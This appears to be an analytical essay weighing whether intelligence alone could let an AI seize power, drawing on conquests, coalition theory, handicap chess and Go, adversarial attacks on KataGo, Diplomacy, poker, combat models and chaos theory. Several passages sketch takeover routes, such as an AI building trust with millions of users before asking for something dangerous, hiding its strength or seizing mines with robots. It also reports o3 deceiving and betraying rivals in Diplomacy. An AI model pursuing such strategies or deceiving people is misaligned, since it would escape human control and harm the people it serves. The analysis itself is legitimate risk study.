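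Even when each attempt is likely to fail, a few will succeed if enough people try. If each of ten expeditions has a one in ten chance, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one will succeed, and readers will mostly hear about the successes. The conquests therefore show that a small force can sometimes take over a large society, but not how often this happens. A low success rate would offer only limited reassurance about AI, because many systems might try and one success could be enough.

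### Knowledge without power

Patel's example of a brilliant man without power is Richard Trevithick, who pioneered the high-pressure steam engine. In 1804 one of his engines pulled ten tons of iron along a Welsh tramway, two decades before the first public steam railway. He later went to Peru to install pumps in silver mines, lost almost everything during the country's war of independence, and came home poor. Parliament turned down his request for a reward. He died in 1833 and was buried in an unmarked grave. Patel adds that having many people like Trevithick helped Britain build an empire.

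The inventor James Watt died rich, largely because his partner Matthew Boulton had a factory, money and friends in Parliament. Richard Trevithick's engines were in some ways more advanced than Watt's, but he never found a partner like Boulton. An inventor's ideas can create a lot of power, but much of it may go to whoever owns the factories and ships.

The scientists who built the atomic bomb had rarer knowledge than Trevithick, but some of them could not control how the government used the bomb. In June 1945 a committee under the physicist James Franck urged the United States to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited place before using it on Japan. The next month Leo Szilard, who had first thought of the nuclear chain reaction, collected about 70 signatures on a petition to President Truman. Army officials held on to the petition, and Truman probably never saw it before the bombing of Hiroshima.

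The scientists were divided, though. A panel that included Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi advised that no demonstration was likely to end the war. Szilard and other scientists had more influence at other times. In 1939 Szilard drafted the letter from Albert Einstein that drew President Roosevelt's attention to the possibility of a bomb, and in 1946 lobbying by scientists helped put atomic energy under civilian control. Officials listened when scientists offered something the officials wanted, but by the summer of 1945 the bomb was almost ready and Szilard had little left to bargain with. A superintelligence might be more careful about giving away its discoveries before getting something in return.

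### Stalin and the control of appointments

When Lenin fell ill in 1922, Leon Trotsky looked like a stronger candidate to succeed him than Joseph Stalin. Trotsky had built the Red Army and was a brilliant writer and speaker. Lenin called him perhaps the most capable man in the party's Central Committee. Stalin had just become general secretary, a job many of his colleagues thought dull. It put him in charge of the offices that assigned party officials to their posts, and those offices filled more than 10,000 provincial positions in 1922 alone.

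Local party secretaries who owed their jobs to Stalin helped decide who went to party meetings. When a party conference considered the opposition's complaints in January 1924, only three voting delegates sided with the opposition. The party expelled Trotsky in 1927, and Stalin forced him out of the country in 1929. A Soviet agent murdered him in Mexico in 1940.

Stalin was clever too, though people often describe his defeat of Trotsky as the victory of a dull bureaucrat over a genius. He read widely, judged people shrewdly and understood the value of appointments before his rivals did. Trotsky offended possible allies and missed important meetings through illness. Since intelligence includes skill at solving problems that involve other people, it isn't clear that the less intelligent man won.

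Stalin was also lucky. Lenin wanted to remove him as general secretary, but a stroke ended Lenin's career before he could. Stalin also needed an existing party to fill with his supporters. Trotsky's defeat is better evidence that a well-chosen office can outweigh talent than that talent is useless. An AI that assigned people to jobs in a large organisation might hold such an office, even if nobody had thought of it as powerful.

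### Why rulers need supporters

David Hume explained in 1741 why even a tyrant depends on other people. "Force is always on the side of the governed", he wrote, because they outnumber their rulers, who have only the opinion of the people to support them. Even a sultan who ruled his subjects by force had to persuade his own guards to follow him.

In *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow turned a similar idea into a mathematical theory. In their theory, the selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the members whose support the leader needs. Leaders keep power by rewarding the coalition well enough that its members don't switch to a challenger. In a democracy the coalition contains millions of people, so it is cheaper to provide things that benefit everyone, such as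 roads and public safety, than to reward each member privately. A dictator may need only a few thousand people and can reward them with money, houses and jobs.

A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate also tends to be loyal, because its members are easy to replace. A general who helps a rebel take power may soon be replaced by someone the rebel prefers. In a simplified version of the theory, a supporter receives 1 unit a year and values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's. Staying loyal is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or 10 units. A challenger who is sure to win offers k units a year, but after the first year the supporter has only a probability w of being in the new coalition. Defecting is then worth k(1 + 9w), so the supporter gains from it only if k is greater than 10/(1 + 9w).

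| Chance of a place in the new coalition after the first year | Least the challenger must offer, as a multiple of current pay |
|---|---|
| 1% | 9.2 |
| 10% | 5.3 |
| 50% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 1.0 |

If w equals the coalition's share of the selectorate, a challenger to a dictator with a 1 per cent coalition has to offer the dictator's supporters about nine times what they already get. A challenger whose promises everyone believed would need to offer them only slightly more than they get now.

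This fits Patel's view that power comes mainly from the authority and trust to get many people to work with you. He says Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider the American government legitimate, and that government gives him a great deal of authority. Patel thinks games such as Diplomacy and Go are misleading guides to power because their designers meant them to reward strategic reasoning. He therefore expects automated firms to outcompete everyone else in ordinary commercial ways, rather than a single AI to outthink the world.

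The essay *Intelligence as Privilege Escalation* uses the term "keyholder" power for power that depends on other people's arrangements. A billionaire can move a fortune because banks accept her signature, but a cleverer person with a different signature cannot. Intelligence can help people get around arrangements meant to keep them out, as hackers do. The essay reports no clear case of one person's intelligence bringing a drastic and rapid increase in power since people began to organise society this way, though it suggests that a superintelligence could achieve one. Cortés may come closest, but he needed more than 60,000 allies.

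### Whether intelligence helps to build a coalition

The need for supporters limits a superior mind only if superior intelligence does little to help win them. Adam Elkus argues in *AI Can’t Beat Stupid*, published in The New Atlantis, that it often does little. He compares the AI of many takeover stories to Vladimir Putin planning the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Putin worked largely in secret with a few advisers, and depended on spies and officers who had good reasons to tell him what he wanted to hear. An AI that could act only through people would face the same problem. Elkus adds that people already cheat machines used to manage them, as when Uber and Lyft drivers worked together to trigger higher prices.

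Elkus accepts that these difficulties do not decisively refute the takeover scenarios. Putin's failure shows what happens when a powerful man believes bad information, but part of being intelligent is knowing which information to doubt. An AI could compare thousands of reports and notice when an informant's story changed. Comparing reports would not help if all the informants told the same lie, or if nobody had collected the facts the AI needed.

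Intelligence should help more with some parts of building a coalition than with others. It should help an AI work out who is unhappy with the present arrangements, what they want and which of them dislike each other. The alliance between Cortés and the Tlaxcaltecs depended on this kind of insight, though most of it came from the Tlaxcaltecs. Language models can also change people's opinions in experiments, but someone who has changed her mind about a tax is still far from willing to risk prison for whoever persuaded her.

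Trust is harder to speed up. People judge whether someone keeps promises by watching them over months or years, and thinking faster does not shorten the wait. A machine is at a further disadvantage if it cannot sign a contract or own the money it offers. But an AI with millions of users can build a reputation with all of them at once, and many might already have relied on it for years by the time it asked for something dangerous. Its success would support the moderate form of the sufficiency claim more than the boldest one, because it would have started with the access people ordinarily give their software.

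Historical evidence favours the view that a skilled person can win the supporters needed to gain power, but not from any starting point. Cortés, Pizarro and Stalin all won supporters they had not been promised, but each began with something those supporters wanted, such as unfamiliar weapons or the right to hand out jobs. A mind with only ideas to offer would have to start by selling them, and Trevithick's life shows that this can fail badly.

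### Whether machines could replace the supporters

Hume's argument assumes that rulers need other people to fight for them. Until now that has always been true, since a king could not patrol his own borders or collect all his own taxes. If machines could do this work, a ruler would need only the people who controlled the machines, and an AI that controlled the machines itself might not need anyone.

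Copies of an AI could also form a coalition unlike any in history. Stalin had to watch his supporters because they had ambitions of their own. If an AI's copies shared its goals, it would not have to pay them or fear that they would defect to a rival. But the AI would still depend on people until machines could run the whole supply chain, from mines to chip factories. We can learn little from historical cases about what would happen after that, because every ruler has needed human labour.

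*Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson 2026) considers how a superintelligence would behave if it cared nothing for people but wanted what they produce, such as zinc for making paperclips. In the model, the AI will buy its zinc if a government can punish theft and doing so leaves people better off than tolerating it. If the AI is too strong to punish, it still has a reason to limit how much it takes when people can flee to a rival AI that takes less.

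In the third case, people cannot leave. The AI can take everything once and receive S, but people then produce less, so it gets only s in each later year. Or it can take a moderate amount, T, every year. If it values next year's income at a fraction δ of this year's, it does better to hold back when δ(S − s) is at least S − T. For example, if S is 100, T is 30 and s is 10, the AI will hold back when δ is at least 70/90, or about 0.78. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough for this.

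In the fourth case, the AI has only one chance to take anything. People then produce just enough to live on, leaving almost nothing worth stealing, and the AI has to pay in advance if it wants more. The worst outcome therefore requires that people can neither punish the AI nor leave, and that the AI is impatient. This reasoning works best for things that do not exist yet. Land, mines and power stations are less protected, because the AI could seize them even if people stopped working.

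The model starts with an AI that already has overwhelming strength, so it cannot show whether intelligence is enough to gain that strength. It shows why an AI's dependence on human workers might protect people even when the AI is much more powerful than they are. But that protection disappears if machines can replace the workers. If the AI could take the mines, run them with robots and receive 40 a year afterwards instead of 10, it would get more than the 30 it receives by leaving people in charge. It would then take the mines however patient it was.

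Thompson replies that people could still be useful even if the AI were better at everything, because it might have more valuable things to do than mine zinc. Economists call this comparative advantage. It means that trade may be worthwhile, but not that people would earn enough to live on, or that the AI would leave them the land they need. Thompson discusses a fully self-sufficient AI only briefly, and suggests that people might pay it not to harm them. It is hard to see what they could pay it with if it needed nothing they made and could take anything they already had.

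## Games and combat models: how far skill makes up for fewer resources

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a stronger player can win with fewer pieces. Handicap chess games measure how many fewer, by removing some of the stronger player's pieces before the game starts. Historians can't run a similar test on the siege of Tenochtitlan, repeating it with half as many Tlaxcaltecs to find out how many allies Cortés needed.

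Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which rise with wins and fall with losses. A player rated d points below her opponent can expect to average 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)) points per game, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. Stafford's *Superhuman intelligence already exists* gives ratings above 3600 for the best engines and 2882 for Magnus Carlsen's peak, the highest any human has reached. At those ratings, Carlsen could expect to score fewer than 2 points in 100 games against one of these engines without a handicap.

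### Chess with missing pieces

An amateur can beat a superhuman chess engine that starts without its queen. *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* describes games the blogger titotal played against the engine Stockfish. Titotal's rating of about 1100 implied roughly a one in a million chance of winning a level game. With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal lost only one game in ten. With two bishops missing, the results were about even, but with one rook missing, titotal needed about 50 games to get a win.

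titotal avoided risks and swapped pieces at every chance. By the usual count, a full army is worth 39 points and an army without its queen 30. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, 27 points face 18, so the lead grows from 30 to 50 per cent and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. titotal concluded that some shortage of resources will always be too great for intelligence to overcome, and that humans might have such an advantage over a rogue AI they caught early.

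By the usual count, two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, which doesn't explain why the missing rook was so much harder to exploit. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) suggests different values for the start of a game: about 3 for a knight, 3.5 for a bishop, 4 for a rook and 8 for a queen. A resource is worth less while its owner can't use it, and a rook starts in the corner, where it does little for many moves. On this count, the missing rook gave titotal an advantage of 4 points, the two missing bishops 7 and the missing queen 8, which fits the results much better.

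Stockfish was also the wrong engine for the test. A commenter on *When do brains beat brawn in chess* pointed out that engines like it choose moves on the assumption that the opponent will play perfectly, and so give up most of their attacking chances in handicap games. Against perfect play, every move loses for an engine without its queen, so it has little basis for choosing a tricky move over a dull one.

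The volunteers behind Leela Chess Zero, a free chess engine, have trained versions of it to anticipate human mistakes. Each version was trained on 100,000 to 500,000 games, typically against programs that imitate human players, according to the grandmaster Larry Kaufman in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, then changed how Leela looks ahead. The longer an ordinary search runs, the better the replies it finds for the opponent. Joshi's version considers the opponent's options only briefly, fixes the probability of each reply, including mistakes, and then keeps searching for Leela's best move. Joshi tested both kinds of search against the same opponent, with Leela playing without a queen.

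| Positions searched per move | Games won with ordinary search | Games won with Joshi's search |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

Beyond a certain point, more thinking made the ordinary version of the engine worse, because it increasingly prepared for an opponent who never made mistakes. How much thinking helped therefore depended on how well the engine modeled its opponent. An AI trying to beat people from a weak position would likewise need to predict the mistakes people make.

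These changes have greatly increased the handicap an engine can overcome. Playing without a knight, the earlier engine Komodo Dragon won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 across three matches against grandmasters. By 2024 a specialised version of Leela, also without a knight, had won 14 games, drawn 2 and lost 2 against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman (Leela Chess Zero, *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games*, 2024). Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, then lost 14–2 to Leela without a knight and 9.5–4.5 to Leela without a rook (Kaufman, *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, 2025).

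Those last two matches were blitz, in which each player has only a few minutes. In November 2025, Leela played 31 games without a rook against strong players at a club in Jerusalem, who had 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move, and could win prize money. Leela won 18, drew 8 and lost 5. In all five losses, its opponent had a Lichess accuracy score, which measures how close a player's moves are to an engine's choices, of at least 97 per cent. But these opponents had an average rating of 2166, far below grandmaster level.

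The next table combines estimates from Leela Chess Zero, figures from the forum discussion *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators*, and the results of a $300 challenge described in Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026). Ratings are on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation. A master is typically rated 2200 to 2400 and a grandmaster 2500 or more.

| Leela plays without | Time for each human player | Who can match it |
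|---|---|---|
| A knight | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | Strong grandmasters, about 2600 |
| A rook | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | International masters, about 2400 |
| A rook | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Hardly anyone: Leela scored 75% against players in the world's top 50 |
| A queen, for the opponent's knight | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Only Jeffery Xiong, who won 20–14 |
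| A queen | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Masters, about 2350 |
| A queen | 1 minute, plus 1 second a move | Grandmasters, about 2550 |
| A queen | 1 minute | Perhaps only Nakamura |

Skill makes up for less of a handicap when people have time to think. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that when Leela plays without a rook, its level is about 600 points lower in long games than in blitz. Leela played quickly in Jerusalem, on up to a dozen boards at once, so the longer games mainly helped the humans. If the same is true elsewhere, an AI could overcome a far larger handicap when people have to respond in seconds than when they can take a week.

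Skill also stops making up for missing pieces when too few are left. *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* includes a comment from someone who had played perhaps 15 normal games of chess and beat Leela within about ten tries when it started without its bishops and knights. According to the same page, online results probably overstate Leela's strength, because people who start winning move on to harder games and many copy its fast pace. A player with only a king cannot win at any level of skill, because a lone king cannot give checkmate.

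### Go, and a champion that amateurs can beat

In Go, players take turns placing stones on a board to surround territory, and a weaker player may start with extra stones. In July 2026 Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, started with two stones on the board against KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), a report in the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, puts the value of two stones at about 17 points. Shin lost the first game badly and won the second by 4.5 points. He won the third by 11.5, according to *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026), a report in Hong Kong's 信報財經新聞.

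The organisers gave Shin five hours a game. They limited KataGo to 20 seconds a move and did not let it think during his turns. The machines do better in quick, casual games. Lantz reports in *Go Lives* that the program FineArt wins about 90 per cent of its games against professionals who start with two stones and have a minute a move. Shin chose an opening in his second game that settled a large part of the board early and left KataGo less room to catch up. titotal had swapped pieces for much the same reason, since the side with more resources gains by keeping the contest simple, if it can.

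Two stones is also a rough estimate of the headroom in Go, the gap between the best human play and perfect play. The true headroom is probably larger, because KataGo had little time and does not play perfectly.

KataGo has a weakness that amateurs can exploit. In 2022 Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat it. Their program lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then gradually surrounds the ring. KataGo treats the ring as safe until it is too late to save the stones. *Analysing KataGo* (2024) reports that the attacker won over 99 per cent of games when KataGo did not look ahead and over 97 per cent when it did some searching. The attacker is otherwise a weak player that amateurs can beat. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo-based program without a computer's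 help during play.

Yudkowsky and Soares call one side efficient relative to another when the weaker side cannot predict the stronger side's mistakes. When Carlsen makes a move that looks bad to you, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* advises you to doubt your own analysis. This is sensible advice because Carlsen is efficient relative to most people, though not relative to Stockfish. But Pelrine could predict exactly what mistakes a superhuman program would make. A program can therefore get superhuman results in ordinary play without being efficient relative to humans, even in a single game with fixed rules.

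Wang and colleagues found this weakness by having a computer play huge numbers of games against a copy of KataGo that could not learn from its defeats. Ingenuity alone is unlikely to uncover such weaknesses. Developers could search for weaknesses in their own AI this way, but an AI could also search for weaknesses in people or their software.

Removing the weakness has proved difficult. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences: training KataGo on examples of the attack, which its developers had already done; repeated rounds of attack and retraining; and a different type of neural network. Newly trained attackers still won 91, 81 and 78 per cent of their games against the three defended programs, mostly with variations on the same attack.

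### Diplomacy: winning with allies

Cortés could not have succeeded without allies, but chess and Go don't include them. Diplomacy, a board game about Europe before the First World War, is closer to politics. Seven players start with three or four units each and try to control 18 of the 34 supply centres. There are no dice. Players negotiate privately, then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Because they start almost equal, a player usually can't get far without help.

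In 2022 Meta announced Cicero, a program that played the board game Diplomacy by combining a language model with a system for planning moves. In 40 anonymous online games against 82 people, its average score was 25.8 per cent, against 12.4 per cent for its opponents, and it ranked in the top tenth of players who had played more than one game. Its success seems to have come more from its moves than from its negotiation. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran two dozen more games for *More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) and found that Cicero consistently outplayed people but was poor at deceiving and persuading them.

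Cicero's opponents also did not know which player was the machine. Diplomacy players often unite against whoever looks likely to win, so a player known to be very skilled may find it harder to win. An AI that people already feared would have the same problem, unless it could hide its strength or set its opponents against each other.

General-purpose language models can now negotiate in the game without special training. When the media company Every had leading models play each other in 2025, OpenAI's o3 won most often, largely by deceiving its rivals. In one game it helped bring Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 into a coalition by offering a four-way draw, which the rules did not allow, and then betrayed it. Kaixuan Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a language model, DipLLM, that outperformed Cicero in the version of the game without negotiation. These results show progress in tactics and deceit,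 but the games were among machines, which may be easier to fool than experienced human players.

### Poker: when chance hides skill

Poker adds luck and hidden cards. In January 2017 Libratus, a program built by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. It won an average of 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands (the big blind is a compulsory bet that sets the stakes). The match lasted 120,000 hands because luck can easily hide such a difference in skill over a short match.

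Suppose a good poker player wins an average of 5 big blinds per 100 hands, with a standard deviation of 100 big blinds. She has a 52 per cent chance of being ahead after 100 hands, 69 per cent after 10,000 and 94 per cent after 100,000. A single win or loss is therefore very weak evidence of who is more skilled. A struggle for power may be decided by only a few contests, so luck may determine who wins.

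Bad luck is a particular danger for a skilled player with little money, who may go broke before her skill makes a difference. If she gains μ per 100 hands on average, with standard deviation σ, and never changes the stakes, her chance of eventually losing a bankroll of B is about exp(−2μB/σ²). The player in this example has a 90 per cent chance of ruin if she starts with 100 big blinds, 37 per cent with 1,000 and 5 per cent with 3,000. With a tenth of the bankroll, a player needs ten times the average gain to be equally safe. She could reduce her risk by playing for lower stakes, but she would then win money more slowly. An AI that started with few resources would face a similar choice between taking more risk and growing more slowly.

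### Lanchester's square law

In 1914 the engineer Frederick Lanchester began publishing a mathematical theory of how numbers and fighting quality trade off in battle. Suppose *A* soldiers face *B* soldiers, and any soldier can shoot at any enemy. If each soldier on the first side disables *a* enemies an hour and each on the second disables *b*, the first side loses *bB* soldiers an hour and the second loses *aA*. The sides are evenly matched when both shrink by the same proportion, which happens when *aA*² = *bB*². A side's fighting strength is therefore proportional to the quality of its soldiers but to the square of their number.

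If 1,000 soldiers fight 3,000, and each of the 3,000 disables 0.01 enemies an hour, the smaller force loses 30 soldiers an hour, or 3 per cent. To inflict the same 3 per cent loss, the smaller force must disable 90 an hour, or 0.09 per soldier. A force outnumbered three to one therefore needs soldiers nine times as effective to match the larger force. If they are only four times as effective, the larger force wipes them out and has about 2,240 soldiers left.

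A good plan can change this result. If the same 1,000 soldiers, each four times as effective as an enemy soldier, fight the 3,000 in groups of 1,000, one group at a time, they defeat all three and have 500 soldiers left. Intelligence may help more in choosing whom to fight, and when, than in the fighting itself. An AI facing many governments and companies would have an obvious reason to keep them from acting together.

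The law fits some real battles better than others. J. H. Engel (1954) found that it closely matched American losses on Iwo Jima in 1945, where about 73,000 Americans fought some 21,500 Japanese. His figures imply that each defender was about five times as effective as an attacker, presumably largely because of bunkers and tunnels. Under the law, the defenders needed to be more than eleven times as effective to offset their smaller numbers, and they lost. But Engel had daily figures for only one side. Daniel Willard's 1962 study of about 1,500 land battles found that numbers mattered much less than the law predicts. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes (2004) tried several versions of Lanchester's equations on the battles of Kursk and the Ardennes, and none of the basic laws fitted particularly well. Where soldiers can fight only one opponent at a time, a force outnumbered three to one needs to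 be only three times as effective. Nobody has shown the ninefold figure to be a general rule, so it is best read as an example of how large a disadvantage inferior numbers can be.

### Fixed rules and open settings

Games have fixed rules and clear goals, and a program can practise them without limit. Patel's complaint that games are designed to reward strategic reasoning applies to most of the results above. Leela learned to play without a queen from hundreds of thousands of games, where losing did no harm. An AI could practise parts of a takeover, such as breaking into copies of common software, but it could not rehearse the reactions of governments and armies half a million times.

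The usual reply is that open settings offer more moves, which helps the side better at finding them. titotal accepts much of this, and lists secret information, new technology and betrayal among the things that favour the more intelligent side outside chess. A chess player can gain material only by promoting a pawn, while an agent in the world can earn money, recruit people or build machines. A commenter on titotal's essay adds that a hostile AI would not reveal itself at its weakest moment, so humans might never get to use their initial advantage.

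But people can make unexpected moves too, and at present they also make most of the rules. The organisers of Shin's match limited KataGo's time. The owners of an AI's computers can likewise limit its access or switch it off, which has no equivalent in chess. titotal admits that nobody knows what would count as a queen's advantage in a conflict with an AI, so the rate at which skill makes up for missing pieces in chess doesn't carry over. Extra moves also help most when a player can see where they lead. A chess engine can often look many moves ahead, but parts of the world may be more like pinball, where tiny errors soon ruin any forecast.

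## Prediction: chaos theory and the record of forecasting

Chaos theory studies systems that follow exact rules but in which tiny errors in measuring the present grow so fast that long-range forecasts become useless. This matters to whether intelligence is enough to gain power, because a mind seeking power has to foresee the results of its actions. In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence that knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it, and for which "nothing would be uncertain". Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, reply that no mind, however intelligent, could measure the world that exactly. Its forecasts of a chaotic system would therefore be accurate only for a while.

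### How fast errors grow

Suppose a forecast starts with a small error ε. In a chaotic system the error after time t is roughly εe^(λt), where λ measures how fast errors grow. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. Solving for the time at which that happens gives

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/ε).

If Δ is as large as the system's ordinary fluctuations, the forecast at time T is no better than an average of past behaviour, and T is the prediction horizon. Because T grows with the logarithm of measurement precision, better measurement extends it only a little. If errors double every day, measuring ten times as precisely adds 3.3 days to the horizon, and measuring a hundred times as precisely adds 6.6.

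Heninger (2023) worked through an example from pinball. Three round disks, each with a radius R of 2 cm, stand at least L = 5 cm apart, and the player tries to keep a ball bouncing between them. If two balls roll towards a disk on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart, they meet its curved surface at angles that differ by at least d/R. Each ball leaves at the same angle at which it arrived, so the difference in their directions doubles to at least 2d/R. By the time the balls have rolled 5 cm to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R = 5d apart.

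Every bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. An error the width of an atom (10⁻¹⁰ m) grows to at least 2.4 cm after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a disk, so nobody can predict whether the ball will hit the next disk or miss it. The table uses the horizon formula to show what better aim would achieve.

| Error in the starting position | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
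|---|---|
| 1 millimetre | 2 |
| 0.1 millimetres | 3 |
| 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 6 |
| The width of an atom | 12 |
| A thousandth of the width of an atom | 16 |

The last row is physically impossible to achieve, because quantum mechanics makes the ball's speed less certain as its position becomes more certain. Heninger concludes that a superintelligence with better cameras and machine tools might predict the ball's motion after eight bounces better than we can, but would reach the same limit soon afterwards.

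Some facts about a chaotic system remain predictable long after its exact state becomes unpredictable. For example, weather records show how often it rains in Paris in April, even though nobody can predict whether it will rain there on a particular day next spring. Heninger and Johnson expect a superintelligence to be better than humans at finding such patterns. They add that in some systems the averages also change chaotically, so even this kind of forecast fails.

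### The two-week limit on weather forecasts

The weather is the best-studied case. *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) traces the usual forecast limit of about two weeks to 1966, when Jule Charney and colleagues found that errors in an early model of the atmosphere doubled every five days. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz gave a deeper reason for a limit. Small features such as thunderstorms become unpredictable sooner than large ones, and errors in predicting them spread to the large ones.

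This makes the weather harder to predict than pinball in one respect. In pinball, λ is constant, so better measurement always lets us predict a few more bounces, whereas in the atmosphere smaller errors grow faster. Suppose that halving today's measurement error added five days of useful forecasts, halving it again added two and a half, and each further halving added half as much as the one before. However many times we halved the error, we would gain less than ten days in total. More recent estimates put the limit at 15 to 17 days outside the tropics and somewhat more than 20 days within them.

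Vonich and Hakim challenged the limit with GraphCast, a machine-learning model trained on decades of past weather. For 732 starting times in 2020, they adjusted the starting conditions until GraphCast's forecast matched the weather that followed. This cut the average error at ten days by 86 per cent. In 61 cases they fitted the starting conditions to 32 days of later weather, and the forecasts had some skill for 33 days and were practically useful for 27.5.

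Nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires knowing the outcome in advance. Vonich and Hakim present their result only as proof that such starting conditions exist. When they gave the adjusted conditions to a different model, Pangu-Weather, its errors fell by at most 21 per cent. Much of the adjustment had evidently compensated for GraphCast's own faults rather than correcting errors in the estimated state of the atmosphere.

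Another reason for caution is that most AI weather models do not show the butterfly effect, the fast growth of tiny errors seen in physics-based models. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) compared four recent AI models that each produce a range of possible forecasts. In all four, errors spread from small features to large ones as they should, but the models poorly reproduced the rapid early growth of the smallest errors. The comparison covered a single five-day period. If GraphCast has the same defect, its 33-day result may reflect that defect as much as the predictability of the atmosphere.

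*Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces AI weather models' failure to reproduce the butterfly effect to training data that leave out small and fast-changing features, and argues that this omission is also why their forecasts are so good. The paper tests the idea on a simple mathematical model of the atmosphere with 8 slow variables and 256 fast ones. A neural network trained on all the variables at every time step reproduced the butterfly effect, but it forecast the slow variables about seven times worse than a network trained only on the slow ones at longer intervals. Pangu-Weather showed a similar trade-off. The version that moves forward a day at a time gave skilful forecasts for 9.3 days, while the version that moves an hour at a time had faster-growing errors and gave skilful forecasts for only 2 days. Part of that difference may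 instead arise because the hourly version feeds its own errors back into itself 24 times a day.

A forecaster can sometimes predict further ahead by ignoring detail. Hassanzadeh and colleagues recall one earlier estimate that forecasting the weather from past data alone would take 10³⁰ years of records. Today's models do it with about 40 years. That is a good reason to distrust claims that a forecast is impossible, unless someone has derived the limit as carefully as Heninger did for pinball. But neither the 2025 nor the 2026 results include a forecast, made without knowing the outcome, that stayed useful far beyond two weeks.

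### Computational irreducibility

A process can be hard to predict even when the forecaster knows its starting state perfectly. Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software entrepreneur, calls a process computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to its outcome. The only way to learn what happens at step 1,000 is to work through the 999 steps before it.

Wolfram's best-known example, Rule 30, works on a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's colour if the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. Otherwise it takes the same colour as its left neighbour. A single black cell soon produces a pattern so irregular that Wolfram's company used it to generate random numbers. Anyone can write down the first row exactly, so there is no measurement error.

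A superintelligence would cope differently with irreducibility and chaos, which people often confuse. A computer that works ten times as fast can simulate an irreducible process ten times as far in the same time. Extra speed doesn't help with chaos when, like a pinball player with all the computing power she needs, the forecaster lacks only a precise enough measurement. To forecast an economy by brute simulation, a machine would have to run the simulation faster than the economy itself and start from accurate data on millions of people, and chaos would still limit the forecast.

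Ball relies on something like irreducibility when he writes that nobody can calculate in advance what some complex systems will do. That is true of their details, but a planner may not need them. In 2004 the physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed that some irreducible systems of cells become predictable when the observer groups the cells into blocks and ignores what happens inside each block.

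### Barak and Edelman's argument

Barak and Edelman use these limits to argue about who would win a struggle between humans and AI. They assume for the sake of argument that someone will build an AI far better than every human in many fields, and ask where its extra ability would matter. Everyone does well at easy forecasts by using rules of thumb, and everyone does badly at very distant ones. They quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock's advice to work on questions in "the Goldilocks zone of difficulty, where effort pays off the most", and expect AI to have its greatest advantage there.

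Barak and Edelman then divide work by how soon people can judge it. Engineers and programmers mostly produce things that others can test straight away. The leaders of companies and countries choose strategies whose results may take a decade to judge. Even an AI's two-week conversion of a 500,000-line program has a short-term goal, because people can check whether the new program works. They therefore think AI will improve on human engineers much more than on human chief executives.

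Barak and Edelman also argue that an AI with long-term plans would face humans aided by their own AI tools, which write code, find security flaws and simulate the effects of decisions, but have no goals beyond the task at hand. If planning years ahead brings little extra benefit, the long-term planner has no decisive advantage over people with such tools. A takeover would require AIs with long-term goals to dominate all others in several important fields, and Barak and Edelman doubt that they would.

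Barak and Edelman compare two ways of using AI to run a company. An AI adviser might suggest selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the human in charge could check a few months later whether market share had risen. An AI chief executive might instead pursue a strategy like a queen sacrifice in chess, justified only by a tree of moves and countermoves too large for anyone to check. The board would have to trust the AI blindly for years. They see little evidence that such strategies work in a world with so many surprises.

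They also think long-term planning is hard to teach a machine. Suppose an AI in training is rewarded only at the end of a 100-step task, and each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end. It will reach the end only 0.6 per cent of the time, so it will rarely learn anything. A chess program can return to an earlier position and try another move, but a company that has offended its biggest customer cannot go back and try something else.

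### Where the argument is weak

The evidence offered for it is Swedish test scores, but leaders would have modest scores even if intelligence helped at every level. The argument from prediction is stronger, although it also needs revision. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), from the same investigation as Heninger's pinball example, points out that how far ahead an event lies is a poor measure of how hard it is to predict. A solar eclipse is easy to predict a century ahead, but a pinball's path is practically impossible to predict beyond a few seconds.

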